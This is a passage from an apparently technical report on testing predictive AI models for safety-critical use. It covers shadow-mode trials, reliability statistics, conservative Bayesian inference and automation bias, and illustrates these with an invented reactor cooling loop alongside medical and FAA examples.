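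A hospital can avoid most of these dilemmas by withholding the model's outputs from everyone until the outcome is known, as Kwong and colleagues' kidney trial came close to doing. But this becomes harder to defend as evidence builds up. If 120 of the first 200 warnings prove right and staff had missed most of those patients, the hospital would need a very good reason to withhold warnings for another six months.

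The trial team should therefore decide in advance who may see the outputs, which findings they must report, and what interim result would end shadow mode. An independent committee can check the interim results, as in a drug trial. If somebody passes on a warning from the model, the team should mark that case in the log, because its outcome no longer shows what would have happened without the model.

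The question matters less in the hypothetical plant, where an independent temperature limit shuts down the loop whether or not anyone reads the log. A plant without such a limit would have more reason to show operators severe warnings.

### Partial remedies

The plant's engineers can run the candidate in closed-loop simulation, connecting it to the simulation code so that its pump commands change the simulated temperature. The result depends on how accurate the code is in the states the candidate reaches, which may lie outside the code's validation domain. Simulated people can also distort the result. In Dauner and colleagues' results, recorded human driving scored 94 when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, and 80 when simulated drivers controlled them. The human's driving was identical in both cases, so the simulated traffic caused the 14-point difference.

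Another method takes less computation than a full simulation. It tests the planner first on a recorded scene, and then on artificial views of situations that its first plan could have led to. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that scores from this method correlate strongly with closed-loop scores. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, still recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in a simulator where other traffic reacts.

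Simulation can also supply the training data that a shadow log lacks. In DAgger, which Ross and colleagues propose, the learner acts and an expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached. The developers then retrain on all the data collected so far, and repeat the process several times. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) applies a version of this method to a driving model that came much closer to collisions in closed loop than the driving in its training data did. The method depends on an expert who knows what to do in situations that the expert would normally avoid.

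**Off-policy estimation** reweights logged outcomes to estimate how a different controller would have performed. Suppose the rule in the invented plant chooses reduced flow at random in one decision out of ten, while the candidate would always choose it. Of 1,000 logged decisions, 100 used reduced flow, and 8 of those led to a peak that was too high. Each of the 100 counts ten times, so the candidate's estimated failure rate is 80 in 1,000, or 8 per cent.

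If the rule never uses reduced flow, the records contain no reduced-flow cases to reweight. Long sequences are also difficult to evaluate, because the rule would choose reduced flow five times in a row only once in 100,000 attempts. The engineers must also know the probability of each choice, and no unrecorded factor may have influenced both the choice and the result. *DEPLOYR* lists similar assumptions for estimating the effect of an alert from records of which staff accepted it.

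*DEPLOYR* can also randomise whether staff see a prediction. Comparing patients whose predictions were shown with those whose predictions were hidden measures the combined effect of the model and the staff's response. Randomising is ethical only while there is real doubt about which group will do better. The comparison also assumes that showing predictions for one group does not affect the other. A nurse who has seen twenty alerts may start checking every patient sooner. If that happens, the hospital should randomise whole wards instead of individual patients.

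If alerts appear only above a certain score, the hospital can instead compare patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who should otherwise be similar. This needs no randomisation, but the hospital would learn little about patients with the highest scores.

The engineers at the invented plant could run a small trial that lets the candidate adjust the flow on one loop by up to 5 per cent either side of the fixed rule, with the independent temperature limit still in place. They would then see the real consequences of the candidate's own decisions. But such small adjustments would keep the loop close to the states already in the shadow log, so a good result would not justify giving the candidate full control. The engineers could widen the range to 10 per cent and then 20, checking at each step for errors in states the loop had not reached before.

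## How much shadow operation is enough?

The answer depends on the failure rate that the engineers need to rule out. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each case and the cases are independent. Its chance of getting through n cases without failing is (1 − p)^n. The engineers want a model as bad as p to survive the run no more than 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

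The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. After 3/p cases without a failure, the engineers can therefore use the zero-failure rule to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p.

In the invented plant, the engineers define a dangerous error as a prediction more than 10 K too low, which is much rarer than an error outside the 5 K tolerance. The model makes 144 predictions a day, and the last column assumes that 1 per cent of these occur during fast transients.

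| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free cases needed | Time, counting all predictions | Time, counting only transients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days | 7 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks | 6 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 months | 57 years |

One per cent is a high estimate, since it means about ten transients a week and the plant's log recorded only two. At two a week, the bottom right figure rises to nearly 290 years. Even if the model had predicted all 26 transients in the three-month log well, the engineers could have claimed only that it fails on fewer than about 11 per cent of transients.

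A model is also likely to pass only if its true failure rate is far below the limit. A model whose rate is a third of the limit passes only 37 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of passing, the rate has to be nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

The engineers can allow for failures by planning a longer run, of about 4.7/p cases to allow one failure or about 6.3/p to allow two. They have to choose how many failures to allow before the run starts. If they plan for none and extend the run only when a failure occurs, a model exactly at the limit passes 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. This is a small instance of the error that builds up over repeated approvals.

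### Why successive predictions count for less

Predictions ten minutes apart are not independent, because the loop's state usually changes little in that time. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) treat each decision by a car's safety monitor as one case, but accept that independence is at best an approximation.

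*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes such software with two unknown probabilities, that a run fails and that the next run fails if the last one did. If the second probability is 11/12 for the cooling-loop model, its failures come in stretches averaging 12 predictions, or two hours. For the same overall failure rate, there are then only a twelfth as many stretches as failures, so to be equally sure of seeing one, the engineers have to wait twelve times as long, which is nearly seven years instead of seven months.

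Transients can be related too. If most of them are repeats of the same Monday start-up, the engineers may learn little more from a thousand than from a few dozen. The calculation also assumes that every case has the same failure probability. Herd and colleagues warn that this can hide a situation in which the model performs poorly.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft designers work with much stricter limits than 1 in 10,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

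The limit of one critical failure per billion hours is less extravagant than it looks. At that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of suffering such a failure in 30 years. They use Bayesian statistics, in which a probability expresses an observer's degree of belief and changes with the evidence. For an observer with no initial opinion, software that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a chance of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing.

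A model that has run for time t₀ without failure has an even chance of running for another t₀ without one. After seven failure-free months, the cooling-loop engineers therefore faced a 50 per cent chance of a dangerous error in the next seven. They could be 95 per cent sure of avoiding one for only the next eleven days.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testers find the frequent faults first, and each later repair removes a rarer one. A bad repair can also add a fault worse than the one it removes.

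In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure rule to the US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

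These figures depend on the size of the fleet. Ten thousand cars could cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, perhaps before the next software update. But the cars would have to drive themselves, since a model in shadow mode neither causes nor prevents crashes. Twenty identical cooling loops would cut the 57 years to about three, if their transients were not all copies of one another.

So testing can support moderate claims but not extreme ones. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Under guidance for the UK nuclear industry, as Littlewood and Strigini report it, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower overall risk had to add separate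 protection, as the invented plant does with its independent temperature limit.

### Counting what was known before the run

The zero-failure rule does not use anything the engineers knew before the run started. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) lets them use some of it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could justify. In CBI, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the rate is below some value (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*). Many complete sets of probabilities agree with that statement, and the calculation uses the one that gives the worst result.

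Suppose the cooling-loop engineers start with confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε = 1 in 100,000, and want 95 per cent confidence that it is at most p = 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, the good possibilities all sit exactly at ε and the bad ones just above p, where they are hardest to detect. After n failure-free cases, the engineers' confidence is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

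| Initial confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

With 90 per cent prior confidence, the run shrinks from seven months to two. With 50 per cent, it is longer than under the zero-failure rule, because the worst-case assumption outweighs the little the engineers knew. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, offer CBI in response to the argument that the required mileages are infeasible. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that CBI could make the testing feasible if developers already have fairly high confidence in the vehicle.

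That initial confidence is hard to justify for a learned model because so much of the evidence has to come from testing, as both the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) point out. In the invented example, the model's predecessor missed the tolerance in 19 of 26 transients, so an initial confidence of 90 per cent would not be justified.

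Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer starts with a limited deployment and uses CBI to predict failure-free operation for a limited period ahead. Each failure-free period supports a stronger prediction for the next. Before the first week of use, the plant would need enough evidence to show that the week's risk is acceptable, rather than 57 years' worth.

### Near misses, staged tests and simulation

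Less serious events are more frequent, so engineers can measure them sooner. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, reported injuries are about 70 times as common as road deaths, so the zero-failure rule needs only about 4 million miles for injuries. But a car that avoids low-speed collisions may still perform poorly in the rare situations in which people die. Takeovers by human drivers are even more frequent, and Zhao and colleagues studied those that occurred during 51 months of Waymo's road testing. However, a driver may take over when no crash is coming, and the software changed during those months.

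The size of each error is also informative. The cooling-loop model's errors in steady running have a standard deviation of 2 K, so an error of 10 K is five standard deviations. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the model would underpredict by at least that much about once in 3.5 million predictions. But an error like the one the missing flow reading caused has a different cause from the ordinary scatter, so a curve fitted to the scatter would not predict it.

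Engineers can collect rare cases on purpose, and they may need fewer than the table suggests. The 57 years apply if each transient must have a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. If that limit applies to all predictions together, the engineers can divide it between the regimes. Transients make up 1 per cent of cases, so a failure rate of 1 in 200 there adds only 1 in 20,000 to the total. That takes 600 failure-free transients, and the plant could stage three a day and finish in under seven months. Steady running gets the other half of the allowance and needs about 60,000 cases, or 14 months. (Each claim has 95 per cent confidence, so the two together have at least 90.)

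Whether this division is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure. It lets the model fail in one transient out of 200, which may be tolerable if there is an independent temperature limit but reckless otherwise. Staged transients also have to resemble natural ones. If the engineers always raise the load from 60 to 80 per cent at ten in the morning, they learn little about how the model handles other changes.

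Simulation can supply cases much faster than the plant. Butler and Finelli make an exception to their argument for slow systems that testers can run quickly, and a model that predicts once every ten minutes is slow. At a tenth of a second each, 30,000 simulated cases would take 50 minutes. But each case also needs a correct answer, which here would come from the plant's simulation code. In the worked validation, that code's own error lay anywhere between −1.4 and 25.4 K, so comparing the learned model with the code could not show whether the model was 10 K too low.

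### Comparing two models on the same cases

The engineers can often show that a candidate is better than the incumbent long before they can show that either is safe. Suppose both models predict the same 20,000 cases. Both miss the 5 K tolerance in 200, the incumbent alone misses it in 60, and the candidate alone in 35. The comparison again rests on the cases in which only one model failed, here 95. If the models were equally good, each of those 95 would be like the toss of a coin, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √95:

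z = (60 − 35) / √95 = 25 / 9.7 = 2.6

By McNemar's test, two equally good models would differ by this much only about 1 per cent of the time. If the engineers had instead scored the incumbent on one set of 20,000 cases and the candidate on another, with 260 and 235 failures, differences in difficulty between the two sets would have added noise to the comparison. z would have been 1.1, and they would have needed about five times as many cases to reach 2.6.

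In the earlier 30-day run, the old model alone was inadequate 33 times and the candidate alone 21 times, so z was only 1.6. Fifteen of the candidate's 21 failures also had the same cause, the missing flow reading, so they can hardly be treated as independent.

Failures are rarely equally bad, but counting them gives each the same weight. A high prediction makes the pumps run too fast and wastes, say, £200, while a low one can lead to a shutdown and costs £2,500 on average.

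| | Too high | Too low | Total failures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent alone failed | 58 | 2 | 60 | £16,600 |
| Candidate alone failed | 25 | 10 | 35 | £30,000 |

The candidate fails less often but costs nearly twice as much. The evidence about low predictions is thinner because it rests on 12 cases, but two equally good models would split those cases ten to two, or more unevenly, only about 4 per cent of the time. This evidence is enough to hold the candidate back. Where a failure could injure someone, the engineers should set a separate limit for each kind of failure.

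The log needs to record the kind of each failure as well as the number of failures. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a car's safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two by intervening needlessly and two by failing to intervene. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not distinguish between them. Salako and Muhammad show that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to interpret it cautiously.

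### After the model changes

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. Each new version therefore restarts the shadow run. If the plant's engineers retrain the model every six months, they can never finish a seven-month run.

A shadow log is easier to reuse than a record of operation, because the model's outputs did not affect what happened. The engineers can feed the stored inputs to the new version and compare its predictions with the same measured peaks. After the one-line repair for the missing flow reading, for example, they could check that no predictions had changed outside the minutes when the reading was missing. They still need a new live run, because a replay does not test the timing of the inputs, and some of the stored cases will have guided the retraining or repair.

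It is tempting to go further and count the old version's record in favour of the new one. Littlewood and colleagues examined how much this can justify for a system that its owners think is better than the one it replaces. In one example, an assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90 per cent sure that the new system is no worse. CBI then gives these worst-case values for the new system's expected failure probability:

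| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

A few tests help a lot, because they rule out a very unreliable replacement. But no number of tests can bring the figure below 0.1 per cent, because the assessor claimed only that the old system was at least that good and the new one no worse. In the worst case, both are exactly at 0.1 per cent. To get a lower figure, the assessor needs evidence that the old system may be much better than that.

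Even an assessor who is certain that the new system is better is not justified in treating the old system's record as the new system's. Suppose the assessor's expected failure rate for the old system is about one in 1,000 demands, and the new system then passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor updates the beliefs about the old system with these tests, the expected failure rate falls to about 9 in a million. The worst case that Littlewood and colleagues calculate is 26 in a million, nearly three times as high, because the improvement may have turned a frequent fault, which the tests would have exposed, into a rarer one that they miss.

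Littlewood and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, and they know of no assessor who has quantified the belief that a replacement is no worse. A paired comparison could provide that figure. With no initial preference between the models, 60 failures for the current model against 35 for the candidate would give about 99 per cent confidence that the candidate misses the tolerance less often on that mix of cases. But nearly all of those cases would come from steady running, so the engineers would need a separate comparison for transients before claiming that the new model is no worse in them.

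## Is it safe to let a doubtful model advise people?

A model with too little evidence behind it to control the pumps might still advise the people who run them. An operator with other information can reject its bad predictions and still benefit from the good ones. The invented cooling-loop model is adequate about 99 per cent of the time in steady running, so an operator would find its predictions useful for planning the afternoon's load.

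This argument relies on the operator to catch the model's errors. To do that, the operator needs time to check a prediction before acting on it, and the nurses who received Michigan's sepsis alerts in April 2020 rarely had that time. The operator also needs evidence that does not come from the model, such as a thermocouple reading, and the skill to interpret it. The operator must also know where the model tends to fail, because nobody can check every number equally carefully. Experiments show that people often miss a model's errors even when they can see the evidence.

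### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the grades came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

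| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time. A hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would not find out who could catch the errors.

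The study probably overstates the harm compared with giving no advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear that the baseline of about 80 per cent is accuracy with correct advice, which may itself have helped. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of clinical reasoning, notes that the figures do not carry over directly to practice because the readers were responding to a simulated system. Wrong suggestions were also common in the experiment. If they were rarer, readers would have less reason to doubt them, so each one could have a larger effect.

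Another mammography study tracked the radiologists' eyes. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent and they spent less time looking at the cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This suggests that they searched less, rather than weighing the advice against the image and choosing wrongly. If a model predicts too low a peak, an operator may likewise see no reason to look at the thermocouples.

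Experts may resist false alarms better. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. A false mark shows an expert where to look, but when the AI misses an aneurysm, there is no mark to check. Three readers in each group are too few to settle the matter.

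Warning people about a model's weaknesses may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

### Are people and models better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

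The result depended on which one was better. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a study by Cabrera and others illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
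| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is the best argument for advisory use in transients, where a skilled operator may well be better than the model. But the cooling-loop model is excellent nearly all the time and poor in transients. Operators rightly learn to trust it during steady running, and that trust is misplaced when a transient occurs.

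Operators might learn the difference from experience, but most of these experiments gave people little chance to do so. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

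With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without feedback, they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its output (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without), but only the negative figure was clearly different from zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may come from something else about the studies that offered it.

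The cooling loop provides feedback within ten minutes, but it has only two fast transients a week. If five crews share the shifts, each crew sees one about every two and a half weeks, with some 500 steady predictions in between, nearly all of them good. Most of the feedback therefore teaches operators to trust the model. The engineers would have to use a training simulator to give crews more experience with fast transients.

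### Where bad advice does most harm

Suppose the invented plant has no fixed rule for transients, and an operator decides each time whether to raise the pump flow. Without advice, the operator decides correctly 90 per cent of the time in steady running and 80 per cent in fast transients. Correct advice raises this to 95 per cent in both cases. Wrong advice lowers it to 30 per cent, which is between the results for moderately and very experienced radiologists given wrong advice. The model's advice is wrong 1 per cent of the time in steady running and, as in its early tests, 40 per cent of the time in transients.

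| | Steady running | Fast transients |
|---|---|---|
| Operator correct without advice | 90% | 80% |
| Operator correct with advice | 94% | 69% |

Accuracy during transients is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 30 = 69 per cent. If transients make up 1 per cent of all decisions, overall accuracy still rises from about 90 to 94 per cent, so the harm would not show in the overall figure.

In general, let f be the share of advice that is wrong, h the operator's accuracy alone, and a and b the operator's accuracy with good and bad advice. Advice helps when (1 − f)a + fb is greater than h, which means

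f < (a − h) / (a − b)

In transients this is 0.15 / 0.65, so the advice helps only if it is wrong less than 23 per cent of the time. Better checking would raise that limit. With the model wrong 40 per cent of the time, operators would have to decide correctly in at least 58 per cent of the cases with bad advice for the advice to help. Even the very experienced radiologists managed only 45.5 per cent. Operators in a transient would also have only a few minutes, and most of the bad predictions would be falsely reassuring.

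### Loss of skill

Regular advice may also weaken the skill that people need to catch errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

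Zhou (2025) reviews the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4 per cent of 648 after it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Zhou is mainly concerned that the patients before and after the change may have differed in ways the statistical adjustment did not account for. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. There were too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately. All four centres introduced the software, so the study had no group of doctors who never used it, and anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the result.

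Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job. They do not consider this harmful in itself, provided hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off.

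Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, which trials should now test. They added that earlier trials of the software would have exaggerated its benefit if doctors in the comparison groups had already lost some skill through using AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without. A six-point loss of skill could account for most of that gap, but Zhou points out that nobody can tell without knowing whether the doctors in each comparison group had used AI before.

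A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
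|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth in the last period were 0.93 times those in the first (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The adjusted Polish estimate was 0.69. The two studies measured slightly different things, but the Norwegian result is evidence against a lasting loss of that size among experienced doctors.

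The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret because they had more than a year of extra practice by the last period, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them performed fewer than 30 examinations during that period. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both results could be right if people search less carefully while they are used to having help and recover once it is gone.

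A temporary loss still matters to an operator, because a model usually fails while people are in the habit of using it. The invented plant could have each crew work one shift a month without predictions and compare the crew's decisions on that shift with its decisions on other shifts.

### Advice to air traffic staff

In November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended an advisory tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) to the whole country. SMART combines about 200 streams of data on weather, schedules, flight paths and staffing to predict congestion and suggest new routes and departure times. A team near Washington studies its output and sends an analysis to the FAA's command centre, which sends recommendations to controllers, according to Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*. SMART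 would rank low on formal scales of automation because local managers can reject its suggestions and controllers still keep aircraft apart.

The FAA started using the SMART tool around Washington's three main airports on 21 September. By 10 November it had helped to reroute 180 flights, or between three and four a day, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each, according to an FAA statement reported in AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*. The savings are estimates, and the figures do not show how many suggestions staff rejected or whether any reroute delayed other aircraft.

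On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's safety assessments, its plans for testing and certification, and whether it has set measurable performance standards, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. They also complained that frontline staff had little say in SMART's development and limited training. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* describes a separate letter in which lawmakers said they had heard that some staff had only days' notice of the tool, or none.

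The lawmakers also worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". That risk is better known from software that generates text, but Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that SMART uses predictive AI. A predictive model can still be wrong, for instance in a storm unlike any in its training data.

The FAA expanded SMART quickly. AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reports that lawmakers had asked about an initial 90-day evaluation. If the 90 days began on 21 September, they would end on 20 December, but the FAA took SMART nationwide on day 50. Officials say that testing, training and assessments came first. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that two dozen House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had still seen no substantive proof of validation, and asked for answers by 30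 November. Their letter mentioned a nationwide halt to flights on 13 November, but the FAA attributes the halt to a telecommunications failure and says SMART played no part.

SMART meets the first condition for safe advice. It forecasts congestion hours or days ahead, so staff usually have time to check its suggestions. A poor suggestion would mostly waste time and fuel, but one that sent too many aircraft into a busy area could overload the controllers there.

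The other conditions are less certain. SMART gathers the data into a single platform, so staff who check a suggestion there may rely on the same faulty feed that produced it. Several groups handle each recommendation, but that adds little protection if each assumes an earlier one checked it. Staff can't know when to distrust a suggestion unless the FAA tells them how the tool performs in different situations, particularly severe weather.

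The FAA could audit how well people check the model's suggestions by inserting known bad ones into a training exercise, much as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms, and counting how many are accepted. A high acceptance rate in normal work would not show whether people are checking, since it could mean either that the suggestions are good or that nobody examines them.

### Ways to present the advice

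The simplest protection is to withhold predictions outside the validation domain. In the worked example, this would raise the operator's accuracy in transients from 69 back to 80 per cent and keep the benefit in steady running. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a related experiment from office work, with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had divided the work between people and AI in advance. The average effect in those experiments was positive (g = 0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on.

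The screen should also show why there is no prediction. If it goes blank, an operator may assume that nothing is wrong, and if it keeps showing the last number, the operator may use it. A message such as "No prediction: load changing too fast" helps avoid both mistakes. Withholding predictions does not prevent errors inside the validation domain, such as those caused by scale in the heat exchanger.

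Another option is to show how uncertain each prediction is. Dratsch suggests displaying the probability of each output, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammography study. But in the meta-analysis, neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference on average. An uncertainty estimate can also be wrong in the same regime as the prediction. The conformal band described earlier was ±2 K and missed every fast transient. An operator who saw "590 ± 2 K" during a transient would have more reason to trust a prediction that was 12 K too low.

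The model's record in similar conditions would be more useful. A warning such as "Too low in 19 of the last 26 fast transients" shows the operator how often the model was wrong and in which direction. But given the experience with chest X-rays, the engineers should test whether operators act on such a warning before relying on it.

The plant could instead ask operators for their own estimate before showing the model's. Siddique analyses this theoretically for engineers who use AI to list the hazards of a new machine. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70 per cent of the hazards and the software finds 50 per cent. If the two lists are made separately, and what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses, together they cover 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 85 per cent of the hazards.

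If the engineer reads the software's list first, Siddique expects four effects to reduce what the engineer adds. The list shapes how the engineer sees the problem, checking it takes up time, the engineer doubts any hazard that the software left out, and managers allow less time for the whole job. If each effect leaves the engineer with 85 per cent of their remaining ability to find hazards, the engineer finds only 37 per cent of what the software missed (0.7 × 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.37). Together they find 68 per cent of the hazards, slightly less than the 70 per cent the engineer would have found alone. The percentages are invented and Siddique's model is untested, but it shows how several modest effects could cancel the benefit of a useful tool.

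Making a judgement before seeing the model's advice does not remove automation bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists graded mammograms and then saw the AI's output. When they changed a grade, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI. When they changed only their confidence, they mostly cited trust in the AI. But the first answer leaves a record, so a supervisor can see how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it introduced one.

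The drawback is that entering an estimate takes time. In steady running, operators at the invented plant could easily do it once or twice a shift, which would also keep them in practice. They could not do it in a transient if the pumps had to wait for their decision, so the engineers should withhold the old model's predictions during transients and let the fixed rule control the pumps.

When the retrained model returns in an advisory role, the rule still runs the pumps at full flow during transients, so a low prediction cannot slow them down. This gives the operators time to write down their own estimate before they see the model's, and the engineers can find out how often the advice would have led the operators to a worse decision.

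## Can a physics model or a simple fallback make up for the failure?

Running the pumps at full flow keeps the invented loop safe in fast transients, but it wastes £200 of electricity every ten minutes. To get more from the learned model, the engineers can correct a physics model with it, build physical constraints into it, or let it control the pumps under a monitor that switches to the fallback when something looks wrong.

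### Learning a correction

A residual model is a hybrid that adds a learned correction to a physical estimate:

y = f_physics(x) + g_learned(x)

Here x stands for inputs such as heat load and pump flow. To train the hybrid, engineers run the physics model on past cases and subtract each result from the measured value. The network learns to predict this difference, called the residual. In use, there is no measurement yet, so the hybrid adds the predicted residual to the physics model's estimate.

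The physics model for the cooling loop could be a simple heat balance. Suppose coolant enters at 560 K, flows at 40 kg a second, and picks up 8,000 kW. If it takes 5 kJ to warm a kilogram by 1 K, the coolant warms by 8,000 / (40 × 5) = 40 K and leaves at 600 K. If the measured peak is 603 K, the residual is 3 K.

Suppose all the residuals in the training records lie between −4 and 4 K, and the load then changes by 8 per cent a minute, far faster than in any record. The heat balance gives 606 K and the true peak is 612 K, but the network returns a correction of −30 K.

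| Correction allowed | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|
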